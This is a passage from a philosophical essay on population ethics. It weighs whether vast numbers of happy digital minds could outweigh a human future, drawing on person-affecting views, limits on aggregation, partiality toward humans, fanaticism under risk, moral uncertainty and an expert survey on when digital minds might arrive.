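Most person-affecting views fall between these two. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley describes them as treating some people as "extra", so that their welfare doesn't count in the usual way. On some views the extra people are those who don't exist yet, and on others they are those whose existence depends on our choice.

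Suppose a programme would create 10^20 happy digital minds and leave existing people slightly poorer. The views Thornley calls hard forbid it, however happy the digital minds would be. Soft views permit it if the new lives are good enough, but never require it. Very hard views forbid it even if existing people lost nothing, as long as one of the new minds would have a bad life, which is close to certain in a population that large. But the same rule also forbids creating another human generation, since some of those children will have bad lives too.

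Future humans are extra people just as future digital minds are. Thornley mentions a case in which everyone alive will have a wonderful life, but there will be no future generations unless one person endures the small pain of a scratched finger. If only welfare matters, hard views forbid the scratch and soft views allow the person to refuse it. So these views protect existing humans but not the survival of the species. Anyone who wants the species to continue needs a further reason, such as Frick's.

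Some person-affecting views could support creating digital minds. Most defenders of these views think we have strong reasons not to create miserable lives. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some also think we must keep the future's total welfare above zero. If the future will contain a lot of suffering anyway, it could then be very important to create happy super-beneficiaries to offset it.

The non-identity problem is a difficulty for narrow person-affecting views. In Thornley's version, we can create Healthy, with a welfare of 100, or a different person, Unhealthy, with a welfare of 1. Creating Unhealthy doesn't make her worse off, because her life is worth living and she would not otherwise have existed. Narrow views therefore permit either choice. Many people find that unacceptable, and wide views avoid it by pairing Healthy with Unhealthy as if they were the same person.

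Wide views can require replacing humans with digital minds, though Thornley doesn't discuss this. Suppose the next generation will be either ten billion humans with a welfare of 1 or ten billion digital minds with a welfare of 100. On a wide view, each human is paired with a digital mind that would be better off, so we should create the digital minds, other things being equal. The same is true if the digital population is larger, because ten billion of its members can still be the humans' counterparts. Shiller's principle that we should make future generations better off, even if this changes who will exist, supports the same conclusion. A defender of humanity can avoid it by holding a narrow view, but then has no person-affecting objection to leaving future humans a ruined planet.

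### Copies of people who already exist

If only the interests of those who already exist count, digital minds' claims count in full once the minds exist. Such a view could therefore permit a company to create 10^20 happy minds if doing so harmed no one at the time, and a year later require humans to let those minds' interests override their own.

Some digital minds might have full moral claims from the start. Shulman and Bostrom note that the gains from running faster can go to someone who already exists. If a living woman survives as an emulation and then experiences a thousand years in each calendar year, she is the one who benefits, so the benefit counts even on a strict person-affecting view.

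Copying is more troublesome. Thornley imagines a woman called Anna, whose lifetime welfare will be 80 if nobody intervenes. Alternatively, she can live a stretch of life worth 70, after which surgeons divide her brain between two new bodies. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, each inherit her whole psychology and go on to live a life worth 100. The case raises the question of whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, and copying an emulation would raise the same question about its successors.

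If they are, hard views forbid the split, even though Anna seems better off with it. She is connected to Lefty in every way that could matter in survival, and it is hard to see how Righty's existence could change that. Counting each successor at half weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Anna's life before the split is worth 10 and each successor's life is worth 60. Half weights give 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than 80, but Thornley argues that this split is also better for Anna.

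The remaining option is to count both successors in full. Then enough copies with lives barely worth living can outweigh the wonderful lives the original people would have had without splitting, a conclusion Thornley calls Repugnant Fission. If this conclusion is right, a person-affecting view could require ten billion uploaded humans to copy themselves ten billion times each, producing the 10^20 digital lives of the running example. The swamping argument would then succeed by counting only the welfare of the people the view was supposed to protect, and of their copies.

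### Limits on adding up claims

The digital total is large mostly because so many minds contribute to it, and some philosophers deny that we should always add up claims across individuals. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a football match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Frances Kamm similarly argues that when we can save only one of two people, we shouldn't choose between them on the grounds that saving one would also let us cure a third person's sore throat.

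Numbers can still matter when the claims are closer in size. It seems right to save a million people from paralysis rather than one person from death. Alex Voorhoeve's 2014 proposal explains both kinds of judgment. We compare each claim with the strongest claim on the other side, discard it as irrelevant if it is much weaker, and add up the rest.

For example, suppose that claims are measured in years of happy life, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim against it. A human will lose 40 years unless she receives some energy that could instead give each of 10^20 digital minds one more hour. Together they would gain more than 10^16 years. But an hour is only about 1/350,000 of what she would lose, so their claims are irrelevant and she gets the energy. If each digital mind would gain five years, however, their claims are relevant, and nine of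 them together outweigh hers.

Digital minds could easily have that much at stake. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. A mind that could have lived for centuries but faces deletion after a week has as much to lose as any human. In the basic income case, the energy that gives a human one more day might give a digital mind another year, so even one digital mind has the stronger claim.

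The rule, meant to stop football fans from outweighing Jones, can also favor a digital mind over humans. Suppose one very fast digital mind would lose 10,000 subjective years and a human would lose 40. The human's claim is 1/250 as strong, below the rule's threshold of one tenth, so it is irrelevant. Eight billion human claims of the same size would be irrelevant too, so the one digital mind would outweigh everyone on Earth.

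Voorhoeve has an answer, because he doesn't base relevance on a fixed ratio. For him, roughly, a claim is relevant if the person who has it could permissibly satisfy it instead of a stranger's stronger claim. Nobody is obliged to die for a stranger, so a human life would stay relevant however much the stranger had to lose. Then 251 humans would outweigh the fast mind, and eight billion would outweigh up to about 32 million such minds. This would protect humans well against a single utility monster, but not against 10^20 of them.

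Rights against killing and theft protect humans more, because they don't depend on who has more to gain. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give her heart to someone else, even someone who would then live for 10,000 years. These rights would also forbid digital minds from killing humans or seizing their property.

Humans' right to keep their property doesn't entitle them to state aid or to unclaimed resources in other solar systems. Digital minds would presumably have rights too, including to what they had earned. And if each human generation chooses to have fewer children, no one violates a right. Many deontologists also think that rights give way when enough lives are at stake. They might say that this applies to saving lives but not to creating them, which protects humans before digital minds exist. Once those minds exist, however, withholding energy from them could mean letting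 10^20 of them die.

### Taking humanity's side

In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), Bernard Williams imagined benevolent, far-sighted aliens who study humans carefully and conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought humans would be wrong to weigh the aliens' case as neutral judges, and should ask instead whose side they are on. On his view, ethics is something humans do from within human life, and there is no cosmic standpoint from which our importance could be settled.

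Nicholas Agar relies on a similar idea when he argues, from the human point of view, against creating posthumans. He thinks members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. A posthuman might find human friendship as dull as we would find a life of grazing, but that would give us no reason to care less about friendship.

The simplest way to put such loyalty into numbers is to multiply human welfare by some factor *k*. If there will be either *N* happy humans or *n* equally happy digital minds, the human future comes out ahead only when *k* is greater than *n*/*N*. With a trillion human lives against 10^20 digital ones, *k* would have to be more than a hundred million. A *k* of a thousand, which is already an extreme preference for one's own kind, leaves the digital total 100,000 times as large as the weighted human total. With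 a *k* of a billion, the human future comes out ahead as long as there are fewer than 10^21 digital minds.

Williams would have rejected the calculation. Someone loyal to her family doesn't work out how many strangers' birthday parties would outweigh her daughter's. Such loyalty is more like a permission, or sometimes a duty, that doesn't weaken as the number of outsiders grows. But it must have limits. If humans could save 10^20 digital minds from agony by giving up a public holiday, nobody would think loyalty excused them from doing it. It is more plausible that humans may refuse to disappear for the sake of other beings' happiness, but may not ignore those beings' suffering or take what belongs to them.

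This position holds up against large numbers better than any multiplier does, though it gives only humans a reason to keep humanity going. Digital minds could be loyal to their own kind, and a theory that lets each side favour itself doesn't determine who should get the disputed energy. Shulman and Bostrom mention contractarian theories, which base fair shares on what each party could secure by bargaining. On some of these, humans would deserve a large share for as long as they held most of the power. If digital minds later became more powerful, the same reasoning would favour them.

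### The comparison with racial supremacy

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether defending a special privilege for humans would be like defending racial supremacy. People once thought it obvious that they could favour their own race, and used that belief to justify oppression. Appealing to loyalty doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a white supremacist can be sincerely loyal to other white people.

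One reply is that digital minds may differ from us in ways that matter, and that treating very different beings differently isn't bigotry. Shulman and Bostrom accept this, but it doesn't apply to emulations, which could be almost exactly like the people they were copied from. It also doesn't justify treating a mind worse for having greater needs or higher moral status than we do.

A second reply appeals to ordinary practice. States give more aid to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners who would benefit more, and most people accept this. The usual justification is that we owe more to members of our own communities. But digital minds might join those communities as advisers, administrators and personal assistants. Many people could end up with closer ties to them than to distant humans, in which case the reply would favour the digital minds.

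Williams himself replied that racists rarely treat race as a reason in itself. They claim that the other group is less intelligent or less honest, and these claims are false. "She's a human being" is different, because people offer it as a reason to help someone without thinking it needs further support. This is a fairly good description of how people talk, but a racist who dropped the false claims and said plainly that he preferred his own race would be no better. The preference for humans also went unchallenged for a long time partly because no other creature could argue with us about it.

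The partialist's best answer is probably to distinguish equal moral status from special ties. Shulman and Bostrom discuss principles on which two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. A parent can agree that every child has equal status and still read bedtime stories only to her own. Humans could likewise recognise emulations as equals while caring especially about continuing their own families and traditions. Racial supremacy differs because it denies equal status and usually licenses taking things from other people. A partialist who avoids both has a fair defence, though it supports only modest privileges and not a claim to all shared resources.

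### Eigenism

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to give partial concern an exact form. Each agent has an identity pattern, *u*, made up of memories, values, relationships and traits, and other beings carry parts of it. What the agent has reason to promote is

*S*<sub>u</sub> = Σ *c*<sub>u</sub>(*i*) × *w*(*i*),

where *w*(*i*) is the welfare of being *i* and *c*<sub>u</sub>(*i*) is its connectedness to the pattern. An egoist gives herself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0, and a utilitarian gives everyone the same figure. Hendrycks thinks the right answer lies in between.

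His preferred measure comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's method for sharing credit among people who produce something together. In a simplified version, the pattern consists of separate pieces of information, and everyone who carries a piece shares the credit for it equally. You and your sister each get half the credit for a childhood holiday that only you two remember, and each speaker of a language with a billion speakers gets a billionth. The shares of everyone now alive add up to 1, so copying someone divides the existing concern without increasing it.

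A community can have a pattern too. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for an AI that feels euphoria thousands of times more intense than any human can. He thinks selling them would betray the office, because a mayor is responsible for the city's own pattern of laws, memory and trust, and the AI has no part in it.

He applies the same reasoning to replacement. Suppose *M* newcomers join *N* existing people, and the newcomers share only a generic fraction *g* of the community's pattern, such as its language. However many there are, their combined connectedness never exceeds *g*. Adding them changes the community's interest by about

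*g* × *M*/(*N* + *M*) × (*w*<sub>new</sub> − *w*<sub>old</sub>).

Hendrycks takes the newcomers' lives to be barely worth living, as in the Repugnant Conclusion, so the result is negative. But the strongest case for replacement concerns minds much happier than we are. Let *g* be 1 percent and let existing people have a welfare of 1. Adding a vast population with a welfare of 100 raises the community's interest from 1 to almost 2. If the newcomers replace everyone, the rest of the pattern disappears and the total is 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as before. If the newcomers' welfare is above 100, replacement is an improvement. Eigenism limits what larger numbers can add but, like Hurka's theory, it doesn't limit what happier lives can add.

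The theory also probably doesn't favour humans as such. Hendrycks gives illustrative estimates of connectedness for a typical person. The person herself gets 0.577, her spouse 0.093, and a close AI companion, assuming it is sentient, 0.070. All 7.8 billion foreign strangers together get 0.0049, so the AI companion counts about fourteen times as much as most of the human race combined. Connectedness also fades over time, so humans a million years from now would count for very little. And since, under the theory, value lies in the pattern and not the body, a happy emulation of each person could preserve almost everything that matters under it. Hendrycks says he doesn't propose to replace embodied human life, but an exact emulation would get the same credit as the original.

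*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, objects that similarity isn't morally important. If two alien species have equally rich mental lives, it seems absurd to care more about one because its members' brains are more like ours. The post also argues that Eigenism misdescribes love. People help their children for the children's sake, and wouldn't save a stranger's child over their own if they learned that the stranger's child resembled them more. Hendrycks could reply that shared history counts for most of the connection, but that wouldn't answer the objection that we don't love people as parts of ourselves.

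The blog's most damaging objection concerns copies in pain. Suppose someone who is torturing Bob creates a million exact copies of him and tortures them too. According to Eigenism, this is hardly worse than torturing Bob alone, because the copies only divide the concern that he already had. Thornley raises a similar problem for the idea that Anna should have a fixed amount of concern to divide among her successors. Suppose one successor, Lefty, will have a welfare of −100. Anna can add another, Righty, with a welfare of −10, but this would lower Lefty's welfare to −180. The average would rise from −100 to −95, so the idea implies that adding Righty is good for Anna, although it nearly doubles the suffering.

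The same averaging affects whole populations. If everyone alive has a welfare of −100, Eigenism implies that adding a huge number of people at −90 makes things better, because some of the concern shifts to the newcomers. It also implies that if everyone is very happy, adding slightly less happy people makes things worse, even if existing people benefit from their arrival, provided the benefit is small enough.

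Hendrycks notes that sharing out credit among copies isn't essential to Eigenism, so he could drop it. Each tortured copy of Bob would then count in full, but so would each digital mind's share of the generic 1 percent. If 10^20 digital minds each had a connectedness of 0.01 and a welfare of 1, they would contribute 10^18, while the ten billion existing humans could contribute at most 10^10.

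## What the views imply when outcomes or theories are uncertain

Most comparisons so far have been between futures that are certain to follow from a choice. In practice, people choose policies that make some futures more likely than others, and they do not know which moral theory is correct.

### A one-in-a-trillion reduction in extinction risk

Suppose a law banning a type of computer would lower the probability of human extinction by one in a trillion. Without the ban, 10^20 happy digital minds would certainly live alongside humans. If humans survive, there will be a trillion more happy human lives.

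An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. On the total view, the law gains one happy life in expectation (10^12 lives times 10^-12) and loses 10^20. The table shows roughly what other views imply about the law, using the figures from earlier sections.

| View | Expected gain from the law, in happy lives | Loss from the law | Verdict |
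|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1 | 10^20 | Reject |
| Total view plus an *H* of 10^15 | 1,001 | 10^20 | Reject |
| *H* of 10^15, with a ceiling of 10^12 on all welfare | 1,000 | 5 × 10^11 | Reject |
| Incommensurability, with the human future worth between 10^13 and 10^18 lives | 10 to 1,000,000 | 10^20 | Reject |
| Incommensurability with no upper limit | 10 or more, without limit | 10^20 | Neither option is better |
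| Lexical priority for humanity's existence | More than any number | 10^20 | Accept |

Hong's group prioritarianism doesn't rank the options, because only one of them includes a digital group. People who think there is no duty to create happy minds may support the law regardless of the results in the table.

Lexical priority has the most extreme implications. If we compare the probability of humanity's survival first and use welfare only to break ties, the law is better even if it prevents 10^100 happy lives and lowers the risk of extinction by only one in 10^50. Human welfare would also only break ties, and ties would hardly ever occur, because almost anything a government does has some tiny effect on that risk. A government would have to fund a slightly better asteroid telescope instead of a hospital, at least until human lives became too bad to count as the kind of existence worth preserving.

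The total view has the opposite problem. Suppose a project would certainly bring humanity to a peaceful end, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating 10^28 happy digital minds and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is 10^16 happy lives, ten times an *H* of 10^15. The total view therefore recommends the project even with this *H* added, although the project will almost certainly leave an empty world. Philosophers call it fanaticism to rank a tiny probability of a large enough good above any modest good that is certain. With the ceiling of 10^12, the digital minds would add at most one life in expectation, so the project is clearly worse than keeping humanity.

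### Ignoring small risks

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that defenders of lexical priority can't dismiss a probability of one in a trillion as too small to matter. He considers three ways such a view could treat risk.

The first is to give priority to any chance, however small, of protecting the higher good. Huemer illustrates this with Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece if paid to try, so on this approach all charitable money should go to art rather than to people whose lives are barely worth living. The second is to apply the priority only when the outcome is certain. Since hardly anything is certain, the priority would almost never affect a decision.

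The remaining option is a threshold. Suppose enough digital welfare can outweigh an extinction risk below one in a million, but not a larger one. Two projects each carry a risk of 0.6 in a million and would create enough digital welfare to outweigh it. Each is acceptable whether or not the other goes ahead, but together they carry a risk of about 1.2 in a million, so doing both is forbidden. This violates a principle Huemer calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong.

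A defender could apply the threshold to the whole series of actions. Huemer objects that this would rule out almost any criminal justice system. Even if courts convicted people only when the probability of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, the total risk of punishing an innocent person would almost certainly exceed the threshold over millions of trials. A shared limit makes more sense for extinction, since everyone's risks threaten the same species. But if the limit for all of history is one in a million, a world that runs a risk of one in a billion each year will reach it in a thousand years. After that, the view forbids any further risk, just as the first approach does.

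Huemer also considers limiting the risk to each individual. A court system could then hold millions of trials, because each defendant faces only a small risk of wrongful punishment. This limit doesn't help with extinction, because every extinction risk falls on the same humanity.

The later paper *Moral priorities under risk* defends lexical views against this kind of criticism and argues that they can give satisfactory guidance. Huemer prefers to give up lexical priority. If a violation of some value that is certain to occur gives a reason of finite weight *W* not to act, a violation with probability *p* gives a reason of weight *pW*. This treats risk sensibly, but it makes *H* finite again.

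### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) shows that the problem also arises without lexical priority or the total view. In its example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999, and you accept. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and you keep accepting. After 50,000 trades, you die that night, holding a ticket that had a chance of less than one in 10^21 of giving you 10^50,000 years.

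Every trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of how to value risky prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness**: for any certain good and any tiny probability, some large enough finite good is better at that probability. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity**: in some cases, no increase in the size of a good, however large, can make up for a slight decrease in its probability.
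- **Non-transitivity**: *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, but *A* is not better than *C*.

To see why, suppose a theory is not timid. Then for every slight fall in probability, some larger prize makes the trade worthwhile. Enough of these trades will bring the probability as close to zero as you like. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

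A ceiling on value leads to timidity. Suppose 10^20 happy digital minds exist, and a project would raise their number to 10^100 with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying them all. Under the earlier ceiling of 10^12 lives, expansion adds at most 10,000 lives' worth of value, while the risk carries an expected loss of a million. On this view, the project is therefore not worth the risk, however large the new population would be.

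Close enough to the ceiling, this view begins to have the same implications as lexical priority. Once 10^22 digital minds exist, any number of further minds can add only about 100 lives' worth of value. If *H* is 10^15, a law that lowered extinction risk by one in a trillion would still add about 1,000, so the view implies that the law is worth more than any number of additional happy minds.

### What timidity and recklessness cost

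Beckstead and Thomas give an example that makes timidity look worse than mere caution. A raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes the prize so that 99 percent of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1 percent save 999. That is surely a better raffle. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, 99 percent of wins save 10^1003 lives and 1 percent save nobody. A timid theory might rank the original raffle above this last one, but that would imply that at least one of the changes was not an improvement, even though each change made the prize ten times larger in 99 percent of wins and saved at most one fewer life in the others.

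Timid theories can also make a choice depend on lives in distant galaxies that we can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas show that, because of such lives, a theory that is timid about creating good lives will sometimes not rank one project above another, even if the first would create a trillion times more good lives with a trillion times greater probability. The happy hermit case raised a similar problem for variable value views.

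Bounded theories also favour some policies that will probably help no one. Suppose historians in a utopia believe the past was wonderful but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was wonderful, the world's value is already near its upper bound, so benefiting everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, could then have higher expected value than one that benefits everyone alive.

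Reckless theories also have a problem. For any good *x*<sub>0</sub>, a reckless theory implies that there is a good *x*<sub>1</sub> such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than *x*<sub>0</sub> for certain. There is also an *x*<sub>2</sub> such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than *x*<sub>1</sub> for certain, and so on. Now consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of *x*<sub>1</sub>, a 1/4 chance of *x*<sub>2</sub>, a 1/8 chance of *x*<sub>3</sub> and so on without end. This gamble is better than every prize you could win from it, so whatever you won, you would rather give it back and play again.

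Reckless theories also tend to imply that we should pursue infinite goods no matter how much finite value we must sacrifice. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and correctly believe, with near certainty, that nobody can produce infinite value. They can build a finite utopia or research ways to achieve the infinite. If they are reckless, they will probably put nearly all their resources into the research, and may never stop. In that case, they would never build the finite digital utopia that was supposed to justify replacing humanity.

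### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that avoiding fanaticism is worse than accepting it. In his main example, you can either give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Your donation to the research would have a tiny chance of making it possible to run infinitely many blissful minds. Wilkinson assumes that such minds would matter as much as flesh-and-blood people, but says his example requires only that they might.

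He thinks we should distrust the intuition that funding the research is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss.

Wilkinson also replies to the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argues that we only live once and so can't count on eventually winning long-shot bets. Wilkinson says this may be a good reason for caution with one's own life, but that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, whose gambles can average out. This reply is more convincing for donations than for gambles with humanity's existence, because a single loss would leave no humans to make further bets.

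Wilkinson's positive case for fanaticism begins with a series of trades much like the devil's. He admits that someone could resist it by denying that a larger prize can always make up for a slightly lower probability, and that this might seem a minor concession. But he argues that people who reject fanaticism face further problems. They must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. And they may rank a safe option above a risky one even though they know they would reverse that ranking if they learned more.

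These are serious problems, and several apply to anyone who tries to protect humanity by putting an upper limit on value. But they don't make fanaticism attractive. Fanaticism also doesn't always favour digital minds over humans. If our descendants had the best chance of creating enormous value, a fanatic might give up a great deal to keep us alive, though only until something else offered a better chance.

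Every position therefore has implications that are hard to accept. The total view implies that we should risk humanity on gambles that will almost certainly fail, if the prize is large enough, and adding a finite *H* only means that the prize must be larger. Lexical priority requires us to sacrifice everyone's welfare for minute reductions in extinction risk, unless it uses a threshold, in which case it forbids some combinations of risks that are acceptable individually. If incommensurability has no upper limit, nobody can say that the law is a mistake, however little it does for human survival. A ceiling on welfare avoids all of these results, but it rules out some excellent trades and makes our choices depend on distant lives. Those implications seem the easiest to accept, because a ceiling gives sensible verdicts in both of the cases at the start of this section.

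### Uncertainty about the theory

Few people can be sure which of these theories is right. One common proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. We multiply the value each theory gives an option by our credence in that theory, meaning how probable we think it is, and add up the results. The sum is the option's expected choiceworthiness, which Greaves and Ord (2017) call expected moral value. Their paper, *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, shows that this method tends to follow the total view when populations are large, even for people who think the total view is probably false.

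Suppose someone has 10 percent credence in the total view and 90 percent credence in a view on which humanity's existence is worth 10^15 happy lives and all other welfare is worth at most 10^12. She must choose between a trillion happy human lives and 10^20 equally happy digital lives with no humans.

- On the total view, the digital future is better by about 10^20. Multiplied by 0.1, that is 10^19.
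- On the other view, the human future is better by about 10^15. Multiplied by 0.9, that is 9 × 10^14.

The digital future wins by a factor of about 11,000, even though she is 90 percent confident that it is much worse. It would still win if her credence in the total view were 1 in 50,000. With 10^30 digital lives, a credence of 1 in 100 trillion would be enough.

The total view wins because the amount at stake grows with the population on that view, but not on most rival theories. Greaves and Ord use examples with human populations, in which the same effect protects humanity. Suppose people now alive could give up 0.1 percent of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion people in each century, the expected gain on the total view is 99 times the expected loss on a person-affecting view.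 A credence of just over 1 percent in the total view would then be enough to favour the sacrifice. So this method can favour preserving humanity when the future depends on us, and replacing us when digital minds could produce more welfare.

Critical-level views can prevent this result, because on these views the harm of adding lives below the critical level also grows without limit. If someone divides her credence among several such views, including the total view (whose critical level is zero), they are together equivalent to a single view whose critical level is the average of theirs, weighted by her credence. If that average is 2 and digital lives have a welfare of 1, adding 10^20 of them makes things far worse. But adding humans with a welfare of 1 would also make things worse, so a defender of humanity would need to think that human lives are better than that.

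Beckstead and Thomas reach a related conclusion without assuming any particular way to compare the theories' units. They assume that each theory ranks gambles by expected utility, that the uncertain person does too, and that she respects any ranking on which all the theories agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

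*u* = *α*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *α*<sub>n</sub>*u*<sub>n</sub>,

where every weight is positive. If one of the theories has no upper limit on utility, neither does the sum, except in unusual cases where another theory cancels it out. Someone who is almost certain that value has a ceiling will therefore still be reckless.

To consider whether we should accept these results or reject the method, Greaves and Ord compare insuring a house against a fire that will probably never happen, which is sensible, with giving your wallet to a stranger who promises you an unimaginably large reward, which doesn't seem sensible even if there is a minute chance that he is telling the truth. They think an honest enquirer should probably have a credence of at least 1 percent in the total view and its close relatives, which makes their realistic cases more like insurance.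 They add that in those cases the total view overturns only mild preferences. A recommendation to let humanity die out would overturn more than a mild preference, so replacement is a much better reason to doubt the method than their own examples.

### Favourites, normalisation and bargaining

The simplest alternative is to follow the theory you find most probable. In the example, that would preserve humanity. But the result depends on how you count theories. If the 90 percent is split evenly among ten versions of the view with slightly different values for *H*, each version gets 9 percent. The total view, at 10 percent, is then the most probable, and following it would not preserve humanity.

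Another approach is to normalise the theories, rescaling them so that none has more influence merely because its numbers are bigger. Under range normalisation, the difference between the best and worst options is 1 on every theory. With only two options, the human future gets 0.9 and the digital future 0.1.

However, adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse this. Suppose the third option is 10^20 digital minds in agony, and neither theory limits how bad suffering can be. On the 90 percent view, the agony is so much worse than either the human or the digital future that the gap between them shrinks to about 1/100,000 of the whole range. On the total view, the gap is still half the range. The digital future now leads by 0.05 to 0.000009. Greaves and Ord note that normalising over all possible options would avoid this, but it is hard to say what those options are. Range normalisation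 also works only for theories with bounded value. Some philosophers therefore prefer to equalise the theories' variance, a measure of how widely their values are spread. According to Greaves and Ord, the total view can still dominate on some versions of normalisation, but much less easily.

A third approach imagines the theories bargaining with one another, with power in proportion to our credence in them. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains compared with having no deal. We can add credences as exponents. Suppose two theories are dividing resources, the one with 90 percent credence wants them all for humans, and the other wants them all for digital minds. If each theory's gain is proportional to the share *x* or 1 − *x* it receives, the best deal maximises

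*x*^0.9 × (1 − *x*)^0.1,

which gives humans 90 percent. Rescaling either theory's units makes no difference, so a theory can't win by claiming that more is at stake.

The result of bargaining between moral theories depends on what happens if there is no deal. If humans would carry on without digital minds, that default already satisfies a theory that values only humanity, so no deal acceptable under that theory would replace them. If the richest computer company would decide instead, the total view may have the stronger position. Real negotiators can find out what happens when talks fail, but there is no obvious default when one person is weighing several theories.

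### A small credence in lexical priority

If a 10 percent credence in the total view can decide the matter, a far smaller credence in lexical priority might overrule the total view. Greaves and Ord note that philosophers had already seen this problem with theories on which some differences in value are infinite. In the case of the law, suppose someone has a credence of 99 percent in the total view and 1 percent in lexical priority for humanity. If the two theories give a happy life the same value, the lexical view treats even a one-in-a-trillion reduction in extinction risk as infinitely more important than 10^20 happy lives. One percent of an infinite difference is still infinite, so the law is still the better choice, as it would be with a credence of one in 10^30 in lexical priority.

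But this depends on how we match the theories' units. We could instead assume that humanity's existence has the same finite value on the lexical view as 10^15 happy lives on the total view. A happy life would then be infinitely less valuable on the lexical view than on the total view. The lexical view's case for the law would be worth 0.01 × 10^-12 × 10^15, or 10 happy lives, and the total view would easily outweigh it. Neither theory settles which match is right.

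People might also give lexical priority to things other than humanity. Someone might have a small credence that preventing extreme suffering comes first, or that perfect virtue comes first and digital minds will probably have more of it. If the top values of all these lexical views are infinitely important on the total view's scale, the total view can only break ties. The lexical views must then be weighed against one another, which requires a further rule for comparing their top values.

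Range normalisation and bargaining would stop a lexical view from dominating. If the lexical view ranks options by the probability that humanity survives and uses welfare only to break ties, a 1 percent credence in it would give it roughly 1 percent of the influence. The same methods reduce the influence of a small credence in the total view. A defender of humanity can use them to resist the case for replacement when credence in the total view is 10 percent, but then can't rely on a 1 percent credence in lexical priority to rule replacement out.

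## Whether humans and digital minds must compete

Most of the comparisons so far have set a human future against a digital future without humans. Nobody has to choose between the two if digital welfare never becomes vast, or if there are enough resources for both populations to do well. The first possibility is a question for forecasters, who have little evidence about it. The second depends on how a division of resources would work and whether it would last.

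### What experts expect

Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. Eighteen were researchers on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, seven were professional forecasters, and most of the rest were philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey covered only conscious digital minds with at least roughly as much capacity for welfare as a typical human.

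The median estimates were a 90 percent probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent probability that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that one will be created was 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

Caviola and Saad then asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040 and to estimate how quickly the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would grow after that.

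| Combined capacity equal to that of | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

(The means leave out participants who answered "never".)

The means are so much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries. One argument for fast growth was that when the first digital mind appears, there may already be enough effective computing power to run a trillion of them. This was based on an estimate that a human brain performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a trillion similar digital minds would need 10^27. Other participants thought that government limits or a lack of capital could slow growth.

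These figures concern the capacity for welfare, and a mind in agony may have as much capacity as a happy one. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median forecast for the net welfare of digital minds after ten years was 5, but a fifth of those who answered expected it to be negative. Participants mostly expected large numbers of digital minds rather than extraordinarily good lives. Their median estimate was that super-beneficiaries, with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, would account for 7.5 percent of digital welfare by then, and the most common answer was zero.

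The survey's participants probably rated digital minds as more likely than a broader group of experts would. Most had some connection to effective altruism, the online forum LessWrong or AI safety, where people tend to take the idea seriously. The median probability of digital minds by 2040 was about 50 percent among researchers on digital minds but only 15 percent among the forecasters, though seven forecasters are too few to support a firm conclusion. In an interview for PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds*, Caviola himself called the survey's main estimates "really quite high".

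### Counting systems that look like minds

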